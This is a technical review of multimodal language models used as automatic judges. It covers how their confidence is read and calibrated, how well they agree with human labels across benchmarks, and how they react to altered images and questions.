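# Multimodal models as judges: how well their scores are calibrated, and what prompt ensembles add

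## What a multimodal judge produces and what calibration means

A multimodal large language model takes text together with images, and sometimes video or audio, and answers in text. A multimodal judge is such a model used as a grader. It receives an image with some text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image, and returns a verdict on quality. Developers use these judges mainly because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which compare the statistics of generated and real images or count overlapping words in captions, miss much of what people care about in an open-ended picture or answer. The practice grew out of text-only work in which one language model grades another's writing.

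No judge always agrees with people, so its confidence matters as well as its verdicts. If the confidence is reliable, a developer can accept the high-confidence verdicts and pass the low-confidence ones to a person. Researchers have therefore tried to make the confidence more reliable, for instance with prompt ensembles, which ask the judge the same question in several wordings and combine the answers.

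Suppose an image generator produces two pictures for the caption "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door". The first has lovely light, but the door is green. The second has the right colours, but the bicycle's front wheel is slightly bent. A person picks the second, and that choice is the human label. The judge gets the same pictures and caption, along with an instruction. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical instruction, which casts the model as a technical expert and lists criteria such as composition, lighting, colour, sharpness, and the absence of artifacts like blur and warping. The model is told to disregard age, race and gender, and to answer with a single letter, A for the first image or B for the second. The judge answers A, which is a mistake by the human label, but the letter alone does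 not show whether the model gave A a probability near 50% or near 100%.

### Output formats

The bicycle case is a pairwise comparison. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for multimodal judges, uses this format and two others. In score grading, the judge sees one item at a time and scores it from 1 to 5. In batch ranking, it ranks several items from best to worst, with no ties. The benchmark does allow ties in pairwise comparisons, which matters when reading accuracy figures because a judge with three possible answers has more ways to miss the human label than a judge with two.

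Each format needs its own measure of agreement. For score grading, Chen and colleagues used the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. For pairwise comparison, they used the share of verdicts that match, along with related classification measures. For rankings, they used a normalized edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one ranking, written as a string of letters, into the other, divided by the string's length. If people rank four answers ABCD and the judge ranks them ABDC, the distance is two edits divided by four letters, or 0.5. The ranking BCDA, which puts the best answer last, also gets 0.5, although it has three of the six pairs in the wrong order and ABDC has only one. The measure is crude, so a reader can't tell much from a ranking score of 0.4 about which mistakes the judge made.

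A pairwise verdict doesn't show whether either image is any good, and comparing every pair in a set takes many calls. The test data that Slyman and colleagues used has nine images per caption, which makes 36 pairs. For 400 captions, that is 14,400 comparisons, where score grading would need 3,600 calls. Score grading also gives absolute numbers, but if a judge gives most items the same score, most pairs are tied.

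### Reading a judge's confidence

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. When the answer is a single letter, those probabilities are a natural measure of confidence. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of text-only judges, give the usual formula. If the model's raw scores for the two letters are $l_A$ and $l_B$, then

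$$p(A) = \frac{e^{l_A}}{e^{l_A} + e^{l_B}}, \qquad p(B) = \frac{e^{l_B}}{e^{l_A} + e^{l_B}},$$

and the confidence is the larger of the two. A raw score 2.2 points higher for A than for B gives a confidence of 0.9. The confidence in a two-way choice can never fall below 0.5, because a judge that gave its own answer less than half the probability would have given the other answer. With score grading the same reading yields five probabilities, one for each digit, so it also shows whether a 4 was a firm 4 or a compromise between 3 and 5.

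A simpler method is to ask the judge to state its confidence. Tian and colleagues had the judge return its choice along with a confidence score from 0 to 100 and an explanation. This works with any model, but the model generates the score as text, so it need not match the model's internal probabilities.

One can also estimate confidence by asking the judge the same question several times and counting its answers. Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the output is), took the majority answer as the verdict, and used its share of the ten as the confidence. They call this "multiple-prompting", which is confusing because all ten calls use the same prompt. The method measures how much the answer varies under random sampling, whereas a prompt ensemble measures how much it varies with the wording.

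The methods described later for weighting a prompt ensemble require the probability the judge gives to each possible answer under each wording of the prompt. Token probabilities supply this in one call per wording, but most companies have stopped providing them for their newest models.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless "reasoning effort", which sets how much the model reasons before answering, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, so a judge built on one of those three can still return token probabilities if it answers without reasoning. Support varied in the previous generation. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer's survey found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternative tokens with their probabilities, while GPT-5.2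 and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error when asked for two or more. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 worked with twenty. For a two-way verdict, the probability of the chosen letter is nearly enough, because most of the remaining probability belongs to the other letter. It is not enough for a score from 1 to 5, because the remaining probability is split among four other scores.

Google added token probabilities to Gemini and dropped them from newer models within about a year. Dong (2025) announced them in July 2025 in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. A developer later reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to refuse a request for them that had worked until that day. When J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the answer on Google's developer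 forum was that the change was intended and that no 3.x model returns token probabilities. xAI's *Chat Completions* reference lists them as unsupported for Grok 4.20 and all newer models, and notes that the interface silently ignores the request. Anthropic has an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude, and its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page also lists the request as ignored and the response field as always empty.

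That leaves an older model, an open one, or a different measure of confidence. OpenAI lists GPT-4o, the judge in the experiment by Slyman and colleagues, among its available models with no shutdown date. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, another developer thread, includes a working logprobs request for GPT-4.1 nano. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read its probabilities directly. Repeated sampling remains possible with the closed models, but it is clumsy. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns one answer per call, so twenty wordings with ten samples each take 200 calls for one pair of pictures. With Claude 4.7 and later, it also rejects any temperature below 1, so the procedure of Tian and colleagues would need a change of settings.

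Even where token probabilities are available, they may also be misleading if the model reasons before it answers. The model has usually written out its conclusion before it gives the final letter. The letter only repeats that conclusion, so its probability tends to be close to 1 even when the reasoning was finely balanced.

### Agreement, ordering, bias and calibration

A judge can have any of four properties without the others: it can agree with people, rank items correctly, be free of score bias, and have calibrated confidence. The example here uses five images that people have scored from 1 to 5, and three invented judges.

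| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Exact matches | Pairs in the human order | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | | | |
| Shifted judge | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 7 | +1.0 |
| Constant judge | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 7 | +0.6 |
| Scrambled judge | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 7 | 0 |

(Seven of the ten possible pairs have different human scores, so only those seven have an order to get right.)

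The shifted judge's scores never match the human scores, yet it is the best of the three at picking out the better image. Its Pearson correlation with the human scores is a perfect 1, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. A high correlation is therefore not evidence against score bias. The constant judge matches the human score exactly more often than the other two, but it is useless for choosing between images. The scrambled judge has no score bias, so its average score for this set matches the human average, but it gets every choice between images wrong.

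Which failure matters depends on how the scores are used. A shift matters little to someone choosing the best of four generated pictures, but it makes a claim that a generator "scores 4.2 out of 5" wrong. In a comparison of two generators, the shift cancels out if it is the same size for both.

Real judges have resembled the constant one. Chen and colleagues found that an early 2024 version of Gemini scored most answers around 4 and seldom gave a 1 or a 2, and that the open models LLaVA and CogVLM did much the same. They called this a "high-score bias" and suspected an imbalance between positive and negative judgments in the models' training data. These judges overrate bad answers, which is score bias. They also bunch their scores around one number, which obscures the ordering of the answers and, unlike score bias, lowers a correlation.

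Calibration concerns something else again, the probability that the judge attaches to its verdict. A score of 4 out of 5 is not a claim to be 80% sure. Slyman and colleagues define a calibrated judge as one that satisfies

$$P(y^* = \hat{y} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the judge's verdict and $y^*$ the human label. Among all the verdicts that the judge gives with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should match the label. A judge that picks the human favourite 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 is perfectly calibrated. Another that picks it 80% of the time and always reports 0.99 agrees with people far more often and is badly calibrated.

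Calibration limits how confident a judge should be about pictures that divide opinion. If seven people in ten prefer the bicycle with the bent wheel, a judge tested against one person's choice does best on such pairs by picking that picture with a confidence of 0.7. Higher confidence would be a calibration error even though the verdict is right.

### Measuring calibration

No one can check the definition verdict by verdict, since a single verdict is either right or wrong. The standard remedy is to sort the verdicts into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

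$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(m) - \text{conf}(m)\bigr|.$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ the number of verdicts in bin $m$ and $N$ the total. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest single gap:

$$\text{MCE} = \max_{m}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(m) - \text{conf}(m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a judge returns ten verdicts, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6, and three of each five match the human label. In the 0.9 bin the accuracy is 0.6 and the gap 0.3. In the 0.6 bin the accuracy is 0.6 and the gap is zero. Each bin holds half the verdicts, so

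$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.15,$$

and the MCE is 0.3.

The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) need no bins. For a two-way choice, let $p_i$ be the judge's confidence in verdict $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[o_i \log p_i + (1-o_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

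The expression in the NLL's brackets is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the human's choice. For both measures, as for ECE and MCE, lower is better. The ten verdicts above have a Brier score of 0.285 and an NLL of 0.83. A judge that tossed a coin and always reported 0.5 would get 0.25 and 0.69. The judge above is right more often than the coin but scores worse on both measures, entirely because of the two mistakes it made when it reported 0.9.

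Papers on judges quote ECE most readily, but it has serious weaknesses, one of which is that it depends on the choice of bins. If four of the five verdicts at 0.6 in the example were right instead, two bins would give gaps of 0.3 and 0.2 and an ECE of 0.25. With all ten verdicts in one bin, the average confidence would be 0.75 and the accuracy 0.7, so the ECE would drop to 0.05, because the overconfident half and the underconfident half cancel out. When confidence is too high in every bin, or too low in every bin, nothing cancels and the choice of bins hardly matters. This seems to be true of many overconfident judges. For GPT-4o, Tian and colleagues report an ECE of 39.25% with fixed-width bins and 39.28% with bins adapted to the data.

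A useless judge can also have a low ECE. On pairs where each image is equally likely to be the human favourite, the coin-tossing judge has an expected calibration gap of zero. So does a judge that always reports 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, but its confidence can't be used to choose which verdicts a person should review. The Brier score and the NLL both improve when a judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so a study should report at least one of them beside the ECE. Both mix calibration and separation in a single number, so a poor Brier score alone doesn't show which of the two is the problem.

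Small samples also distort the measured gap. With five verdicts at 0.9 confidence, accuracy can be 0.8 or 1.0 but not 0.9, so even a perfectly calibrated judge shows a gap of at least 0.1. The gap of 0.3 in the worked example is not strong evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated judge would get three or fewer of the five right about 8% of the time. The effect is largest for MCE, because one bin with few verdicts can determine it. In the sampled setting of Tian and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of about 7% and an MCE of 70%.

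In that text-only study, the three readings of confidence gave different results. The test set, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. GPT-4o was overconfident on every reading, with an ECE of 39% for stated confidence, 47% for repeated samples and 45% for token probabilities. It was right on only about half of the pairs, no better than guessing, so the large errors partly reflect how hard the test is. Some weaker models were right on fewer than 30% of the pairs, which is odd for a two-way choice and makes their even larger errors difficult to interpret. The choice of reading mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy was 64% with either method, but its ECE was 18% for stated confidence and 35% for repeated samples, which fits a model that gave the same answer nearly all ten times. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower ECE for repeated samples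 (14%) than for stated confidence (30%), helped by a rise in accuracy.

Repeated samples can also make the NLL infinite. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, the right answer gets a probability of zero, and whoever computes the NLL has to replace that zero with a small positive number. Claude Sonnet 4's NLL rose from 0.69 for stated confidence to 6.12 for samples, but the size of such a figure depends heavily on the number substituted.

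### Wording and position

All of these measures treat the judge's confidence in each case as a single fixed value. But the verdict can change when someone rephrases the instruction or swaps the order of the images, although neither change affects which image is better.

Slyman and colleagues wrote 100 instructions that all pose the same question but vary the persona, the template and the list of criteria. With a wording picked at random, GPT-4o, acting as the judge, agreed with the human preference on 66.7% of pairs. When they took ten wordings and kept the one that did best on 20 labelled pairs, agreement rose to 81.2%. In a two-way choice, if accuracy differs by 14.5 points between two wordings, the judge must give different verdicts on at least 14.5% of the pairs, and probably on more, because some changes correct errors and others introduce them. Phrasing doesn't explain the whole difference,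 because some of the instructions also reverse the order of the inputs or replace the answer labels "A" and "B" with numbers.

Sensitivity to order is called position bias, a tendency to favour an item because of where it appears. Chen and colleagues list it among the faults of multimodal judges. The test is to ask the judge the same question twice, swapping the order the second time. Suppose it gives "the first image" a probability of 0.8 when the green-door picture comes first, and 0.6 when that picture comes second. It has contradicted itself by favouring the first image both times. Its probability for the green-door picture was 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other, and the average, 0.6, represents its judgement better than the 0.8 from a single call. Repeating the original question ten times would not have exposed the problem, because the order and wording would have been the same each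 time.

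## Benchmark studies: how often judges agree with people

To benchmark a judge, researchers give it items that people have labelled and report how well its verdicts match the labels, usually as a correlation for score grading and an accuracy for pairwise comparison. The result depends on the judge, the choice of items, the people who labelled them, and how the researchers handled disagreements between labellers. Published accuracies for strong models run from roughly 50% to over 90%, and much of that range comes from differences between the benchmarks.

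### The first benchmark

Chen and colleagues built their benchmark from 14 existing datasets, which cover tasks such as captioning, mathematics and reading text in images. They assembled 4,414 image-instruction pairs, collected about 17,000 answers from six models, and divided the answers among score grading, pairwise comparison and batch ranking. Six of the paper's authors supplied the human labels. The judges graded only text about images, so the results don't show how well a model grades generated pictures.

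The scores from GPT-4V, the best judge in early 2024, had an average correlation of 0.490 with the human scores. It matched 63.6% of the human pairwise choices with ties included and 77.3% without them. Its rankings had an average edit distance of 0.361 from the human rankings. The paper concludes that judges' pairwise choices are close to people's, but that their scores and rankings diverge.

The three measures have different scales, though. Guessing gives 50% on pairs without ties and a correlation of zero. Very roughly, then, 77.3% is a little over halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and 0.490 is about halfway.

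*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it reports both formats on the same pairs of generated images. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B chose the human favourite in 59.4% of pairs when it saw both images, and in 26.5% when it scored each image separately. The lower figure is far below the 50% expected from random choice, which suggests many ties, since ties count as misses. A second figure for separate scoring, 58.0%, seems to correct for them. Pairwise comparison therefore helped this model mainly by forcing a choice.

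GPT-4V's pairwise accuracy without ties also varied widely around its average, from 64.7% on science questions to 92.2% on questions about AI-generated images. A 2026 reanalysis of the same benchmark, described later, puts prediction intervals around individual scores.

### Video, audio and generated media

In *Judge Anything*, Pu, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the design to video and audio, and to generated media as well as answers about media. They took 100 requests for each of 15 combinations of input and output, such as video to text, and collected four models' responses to each request. Ten annotators labelled 3,000 pairs and 6,000 single responses. Five judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received three kinds of instruction: a plain request for a verdict, a request with general criteria, and a request with a checklist for the specific case. Each result combined three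 runs with slightly different prompts, so it came from a small prompt ensemble.

The abstract reports that judges agreed with people on 66.55% of pairs and 42.79% of scores for answers about media, and on 53.37% and 30.05% for generated media. It calls these figures averages, but they come from a panel that pooled the five judges' checklist verdicts, by majority vote for pairs and by averaging for scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro alone agreed with people more often, at 70.60% and 54.57% for answers and 53.79% and 41.77% for generated media. Because the judges could declare a tie, 53% is well above chance. Without ties, the panel agreed with people on 70.71% of the generated pairs.

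On generated media with checklists, the panel's pooled scores had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.562 against 0.494 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the lowest agreement. Agreement was probably low because an average of five whole numbers is often a fraction, which can't exactly match a whole-number label even if the averages order the responses well.

The instructions had large and inconsistent effects. Checklists raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's pairwise agreement on answers from 60.50% to 70.60%. On generated media, they lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 52.55% to 30.27% and barely changed Gemini 1.5 Pro's. More detailed instructions therefore don't always make a judge better, and wording chosen for one model may not suit another.

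Shih, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, tested a newer judge, Gemini 3 Pro, on 280 questions involving text, audio, video or images. The judge had the correct answer and scored each response from 0 to 5, as did three people. For every medium, it ranked the three tested models in the same order as the average human score did. The paper describes the judge as slightly strict, with scores typically 0.1 to 0.3 points below the human average.

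The averages in the paper's table don't fit that description. The judge scored Gemini 2.5 above the human average in all four media, by 0.10 points for text and up to 0.54 for video. It scored Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 level with the human average or below it. Across all twelve averages, these differences nearly cancel out. On video, people put Gemini 2.5 ahead of Phi-4 by 0.71 points, while the judge put it ahead by 1.42. Adding a constant to the judge's scores would not correct that gap. The judge may favour a model from its own family, but a judge that spread its scores over more of the scale would produce much the same pattern.

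*Omni-Reward* widens the range of tasks further, covering nine across text, images, video, audio and 3D. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) returns to ranking. For each of its 240 image prompts, people ordered eight answers from best to worst.

### Scores of recent models

Many newer benchmarks test judges as reward models, whose scores developers use to train other models or to select among their outputs. On the first *Multimodal RewardBench*, with 5,211 labelled comparisons, the best judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both with 72% accuracy. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: text-to-image generation, image editing, "interleaved" generation of text and images together, and reasoning about images. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and both verdicts counted, so a judge that always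 chose the first item would score 50%.

| Judge | Text to image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |

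GPT-4o, the judge that Slyman and colleagues used, was already well behind by this measure when the benchmark appeared. Taking a majority vote over nine answers from the same judge raised the average accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models by only about one point and did not improve Qwen3-VL's.

The paper contrasts these accuracies with a figure of more than 90% for people, but that comparison exaggerates the gap. For the three generative tasks, the researchers first discarded pairs on which nine judge models almost all agreed, which removed many easy cases. Three annotators then rated each remaining pair, and the researchers dropped pairs with widely scattered ratings, an average close to neutral, or a tied vote, leaving about half. Annotators agreed on 95.6% of those, but this filtering had already removed many of the pairs they disagreed on.

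Judges' benchmark accuracy predicts how useful they are. Hu and colleagues had seven judges each pick the best of eight outputs, and the quality of the picks correlated with the judges' benchmark accuracy, with a coefficient above 0.8. The score of the image generator FLUX on a separate text-to-image test rose from 73% to 79% when GPT-5 picked among its outputs.

Published scores lag behind model releases. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) still used GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for comparison on image editing. It reports 74.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the editing part of *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, identical to the older result for Gemini 3 Pro, so the figure may not be a new measurement. Small models trained for judging have come close to these scores. *RubricRM* (2026) reports 72.0% on text-to-image and 75.4% on editing for two models with nine billion parameters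 each.

Most of the evidence on newer general models measures how much they agree with one another. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash grade the same five models' answers. GPT-5.6 Terra was stricter by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the other two were within 0.3 points of each other. The comparison includes no human labels, and the judges had reference answers, which make grading much easier. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 92.2% of 720 samples when it had a reference answer and on 80.8% when it did not. Accuracies above 90% may therefore depend on the judge having a reference answer.

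### Which qualities judges assess well

*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of generated images overall and on six attributes. GPT-4o was the strongest general-purpose judge, and its overall ratings had a correlation of 0.461 with the human ones. It did best on whether the requested objects were present (0.501) and worst on style (0.337). The human raters' judgments of most attributes were strongly related to their overall preference. GPT-4o's attribute ratings were much more weakly related to one another, so it may reach a similar overall verdict for different reasons.

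The researchers then made simpler tests, each of a single attribute. For anatomy, they rendered 3D human bodies with either normal or impossible joint positions and asked the judge whether each body was correct. For composition and style, the judge had to say whether an image matched a stated direction or style. For aesthetics, the judge gave a score, and the researchers correlated its scores with those of a specialised model, AesExpert.

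| | Anatomy | Composition | Style | Aesthetics (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 78.2% | 99% | 79% | 0.671 |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 75.2% | 61.8% | 0.583 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0% | 71.0% | 60.4% | 0.257 |
| Best model trained on the task | 57.6% | 91.2% | 81.8% | 0.847 |

The general models performed at about chance level on anatomy, often labeling ordinary running or kicking poses impossible. When the researchers asked for the joint angles first, the models gave reasonable angles but their judgments were no better, which suggests that the difficulty was in interpreting the pose. Training helped a great deal with composition but only slightly with anatomy. The aesthetics column is weaker evidence about human taste because its target scores came from a model.

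These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better on anatomy. But performance is still uneven in image editing. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) includes 2,251 pairs of edited images, which the researchers kept only if five annotators all agreed. Bai and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.832 on whether an edit followed the instruction but 0.600 on whether the rest of the image stayed the same. Since the annotators were unanimous, differences in taste can't explain the lower score.

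How well an image matches its caption is one of the easier attributes to judge, and the way the judge's answer is read matters. *Multi-Modal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2025) introduced MT2IE, a system in which one model writes captions for an image generator and checks the resulting images. The paper validated two scoring methods against human ratings of images from five older generators. In one, the judge writes questions about the caption and answers them from the image. In the other, called VQAScore, the judge answers whether the image shows what the caption describes, and the probability of "yes" is the score.

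Question-writing gave rank correlations with the human ratings of 0.590 to 0.613 for three open models. VQAScore gave 0.675 with LLaVA-1.6-34B but 0.496 and 0.521 with the other two. CLIPScore, an older measure of similarity between image and text, gave 0.287. When Chen and colleagues asked the same LLaVA model for scores from 1 to 5 in their 2024 benchmark, its correlation averaged 0.184. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but VQAScore is a probability, so it can separate two images that would both get a 4. The probability is used here as a quality score, not as a confidence.

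### Disagreement among people

When people disagree about which of two outputs is better, no verdict can match them all. *AVENUE* (2026), a benchmark for editing video with sound, compared its judges with 13 annotators. Its main judge, Qwen3-Omni, agreed with individual annotators on 67.0% of comparisons, and the annotators agreed with one another on 71.1%.

It is tempting to treat 71.1% as the most a judge could achieve, but the true limit can be higher. Suppose a fraction $q$ of people, at least half, prefer the more popular item in a two-way choice. Two people picked at random agree with probability

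$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

whereas a judge that always picks the popular item agrees with a random person with probability $q$, which is at least as large. If every pair divided people equally, 71.1% agreement would mean $q \approx 0.825$, and a perfect judge would reach 82.5%. If some pairs were unanimous and all the others split evenly, the limit would be 71.1%. The limit therefore depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs, and the average alone doesn't reveal that.

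A judge appears to agree with people more when it is compared with their majority vote, because voting removes some of the individual variation. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), which is not an image study, found that judges agreed with the human majority more than people agreed with each other, but warned that the two figures are not directly comparable. The same caution applies to *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice flaws in their inputs. Its panel of three judges agreed with the human majority about as well as people agreed with each other.

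Raw agreement also includes luck. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 70.8% of outputs. Both marked between 50% and 60% of outputs correct, so they would have agreed on about half by chance. Scott's π, which measures agreement beyond chance, is

$$\pi = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}},$$

and came to 0.41.

Agreement among models is no substitute for agreement with people. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), GPT-5's agreement beyond chance was 0.68 with human annotators and 0.82 to 0.83 with two other models. The paper treats both results as evidence that GPT-5 is reliable, but the higher agreement between models could equally come from standards or mistakes that people don't share.

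Agreement can also depend on who the annotators are. In *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), five American and five Chinese annotators rated 626 images of food, fashion and architecture on questions where cultural expectations matter. Ratings were consistent within each group, but the correlation between the two groups was −0.12, so a pooled human label would have represented neither. The researchers deliberately included items likely to divide the groups, so disagreement on ordinary images should be smaller.

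The six judges in that study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rarely used the bottom of the scale. Only 6% to 16% of their ratings were 1 or 2. On the 213 items that Americans rated 2 or lower on average, the judges gave a 1 or 2 at most 24% of the time. Chen and colleagues saw judges overrate bad items in 2024, and these judges did too. This overrating also made them look closer to the Chinese annotators, who were the more lenient group on most of the disputed items.

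### Failures behind an average

A judge can agree with people on one kind of item but not another, and an overall correlation can hide the difference. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.790 on 24 text items and −0.259 on 24 visual ones, for an overall figure of 0.263. With so few items, the true correlation on visual items could easily be zero, but the difference from text is too large to dismiss.

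*Multimodal RewardBench 2* contains less extreme examples. On text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro was right 79.7% of the time when the images came from different generators and 70.4% when they came from the same one. The lower figure is the better guide for a developer choosing among pictures from one generator. On reasoning tasks where one response included an image and the other had only text, GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when the better response was the one with the image, but only 38.9% when it was the text-only one. Hu and colleagues found this bias toward responses with images in every judge, though it was smaller in Gemini 3 Pro.

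Sorting results by task would not reveal this kind of preference, so *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tests separate judging skills, such as finding errors in a chain of reasoning and avoiding a bias toward longer answers. These tests still cannot establish why a verdict was right, because a judge may reach the human choice from the text alone. Experiments that remove the image test for this directly.

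A judge can also match people's average score while ranking the pictures differently. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), people gave GPT-Image-1's pictures an average of 0.91 out of 1 and the judge gave them 0.92, yet the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.39. For Qwen-Image the averages were about as close, but the correlation was 0.76. People rated nearly all of GPT-Image-1's pictures highly, which left little to rank and may explain part of the difference.

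Accuracy also does not measure confidence. Suppose two calibrated judges are each right on 75% of pairs, but one always reports a confidence of 0.75, while the other reports 0.95 on half the pairs and 0.55 on the rest. A benchmark that counts correct verdicts ranks them equal, but only with the second can a developer accept half the verdicts at a 5% error rate and send the rest to a person.

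## Controlled experiments: how judges react to altered images, questions and answers

Researchers test whether a judge uses the image or only the text by changing one part of an item it has already scored and asking for a new score. The score should fall if the change removes the evidence for the answer, and stay the same if the change doesn't affect the answer's quality.

Suppose someone asks what colour the door is in the second bicycle picture, a model answers "blue", and the judge gives that answer 9 out of 10. The researcher then replaces the picture with a black rectangle, so nothing supports "blue" any more. A judge that gives another 9 probably made little use of the picture the first time. The experiment needs no human label, since it compares the judge with itself. For the same reason it tests whether the judge uses the evidence, not whether its scores are right. (Slyman and colleagues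 ran a related check, covered later, on whether a judge stays neutral where people's demographics should not matter.)

### Removing and swapping parts of the input

Lee, Park and Im (2026) ran this experiment on 26 models in *MM-JudgeBias*. Their 1,804 samples draw on 29 existing datasets, and nearly all consist of an image, a question about it and a model's answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three candidate questions per image. Human reviewers chose the best one and rejected it if someone could answer it without the image. Each judge scored the same answer twice from 1 to 10, once with the original input and once after one of nine alterations to the rest of the input. Each alteration was tested on about 200 samples.

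Five of the alterations should lower the score. For these the paper uses a measure called Bias-Deviation (BD). If $y$ is the original score and $\hat{y}$ the score after the alteration, then

$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}\;\middle|\; y>1\right].$$

This is the average fall in score as a share of the largest possible fall. For example, a drop from 9 to 3 is six points out of a possible eight, or 0.75. A score that stays the same or rises counts as 0, and the average leaves out answers that began at 1 because their scores could not fall.

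The other four alterations should make no difference, and the measure for them is Bias-Conformity (BC). With $S = 10$ as the top of the scale,

$$\text{BC} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{|y-\hat{y}|}{\max(y-1,\;S-y)}\right].$$

If a score falls from 8 to 6, it has moved two points out of a possible seven, so the BC is $1 - 2/7$, or 0.71.

Higher is better for both measures. The table gives results for three judges with extended reasoning switched on, and the average over all judges tested.

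| Alteration | Score should | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | fall | 0.912 | 0.680 | 0.192 | 0.287 |
| Question deleted | fall | 0.278 | 0.589 | 0.211 | 0.317 |
| Black image and question deleted | fall | 0.988 | 0.917 | 0.200 | 0.547 |
| Unrelated question | fall | 0.982 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Unrelated image | fall | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.296 | 0.516 |
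| Caption added to the question | stay | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.856 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | stay | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.961 | 0.905 |
| Image rotated, recoloured or otherwise transformed | stay | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.867 | 0.835 |
| Keyword or question written on the image | stay | 0.933 | 0.903 | 0.908 | 0.874 |

Nearly every judge marked an answer down when the question was swapped for an unrelated one, a mismatch it could detect by comparing two pieces of text. An unrelated image is just as serious a mismatch, but detecting it requires looking at the image. GPT-5.1 scored a perfect 1.000 for the swapped question and 0.296 for the swapped image, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each scored almost the same on both. General ability doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, scored only 0.337 for the swapped image.

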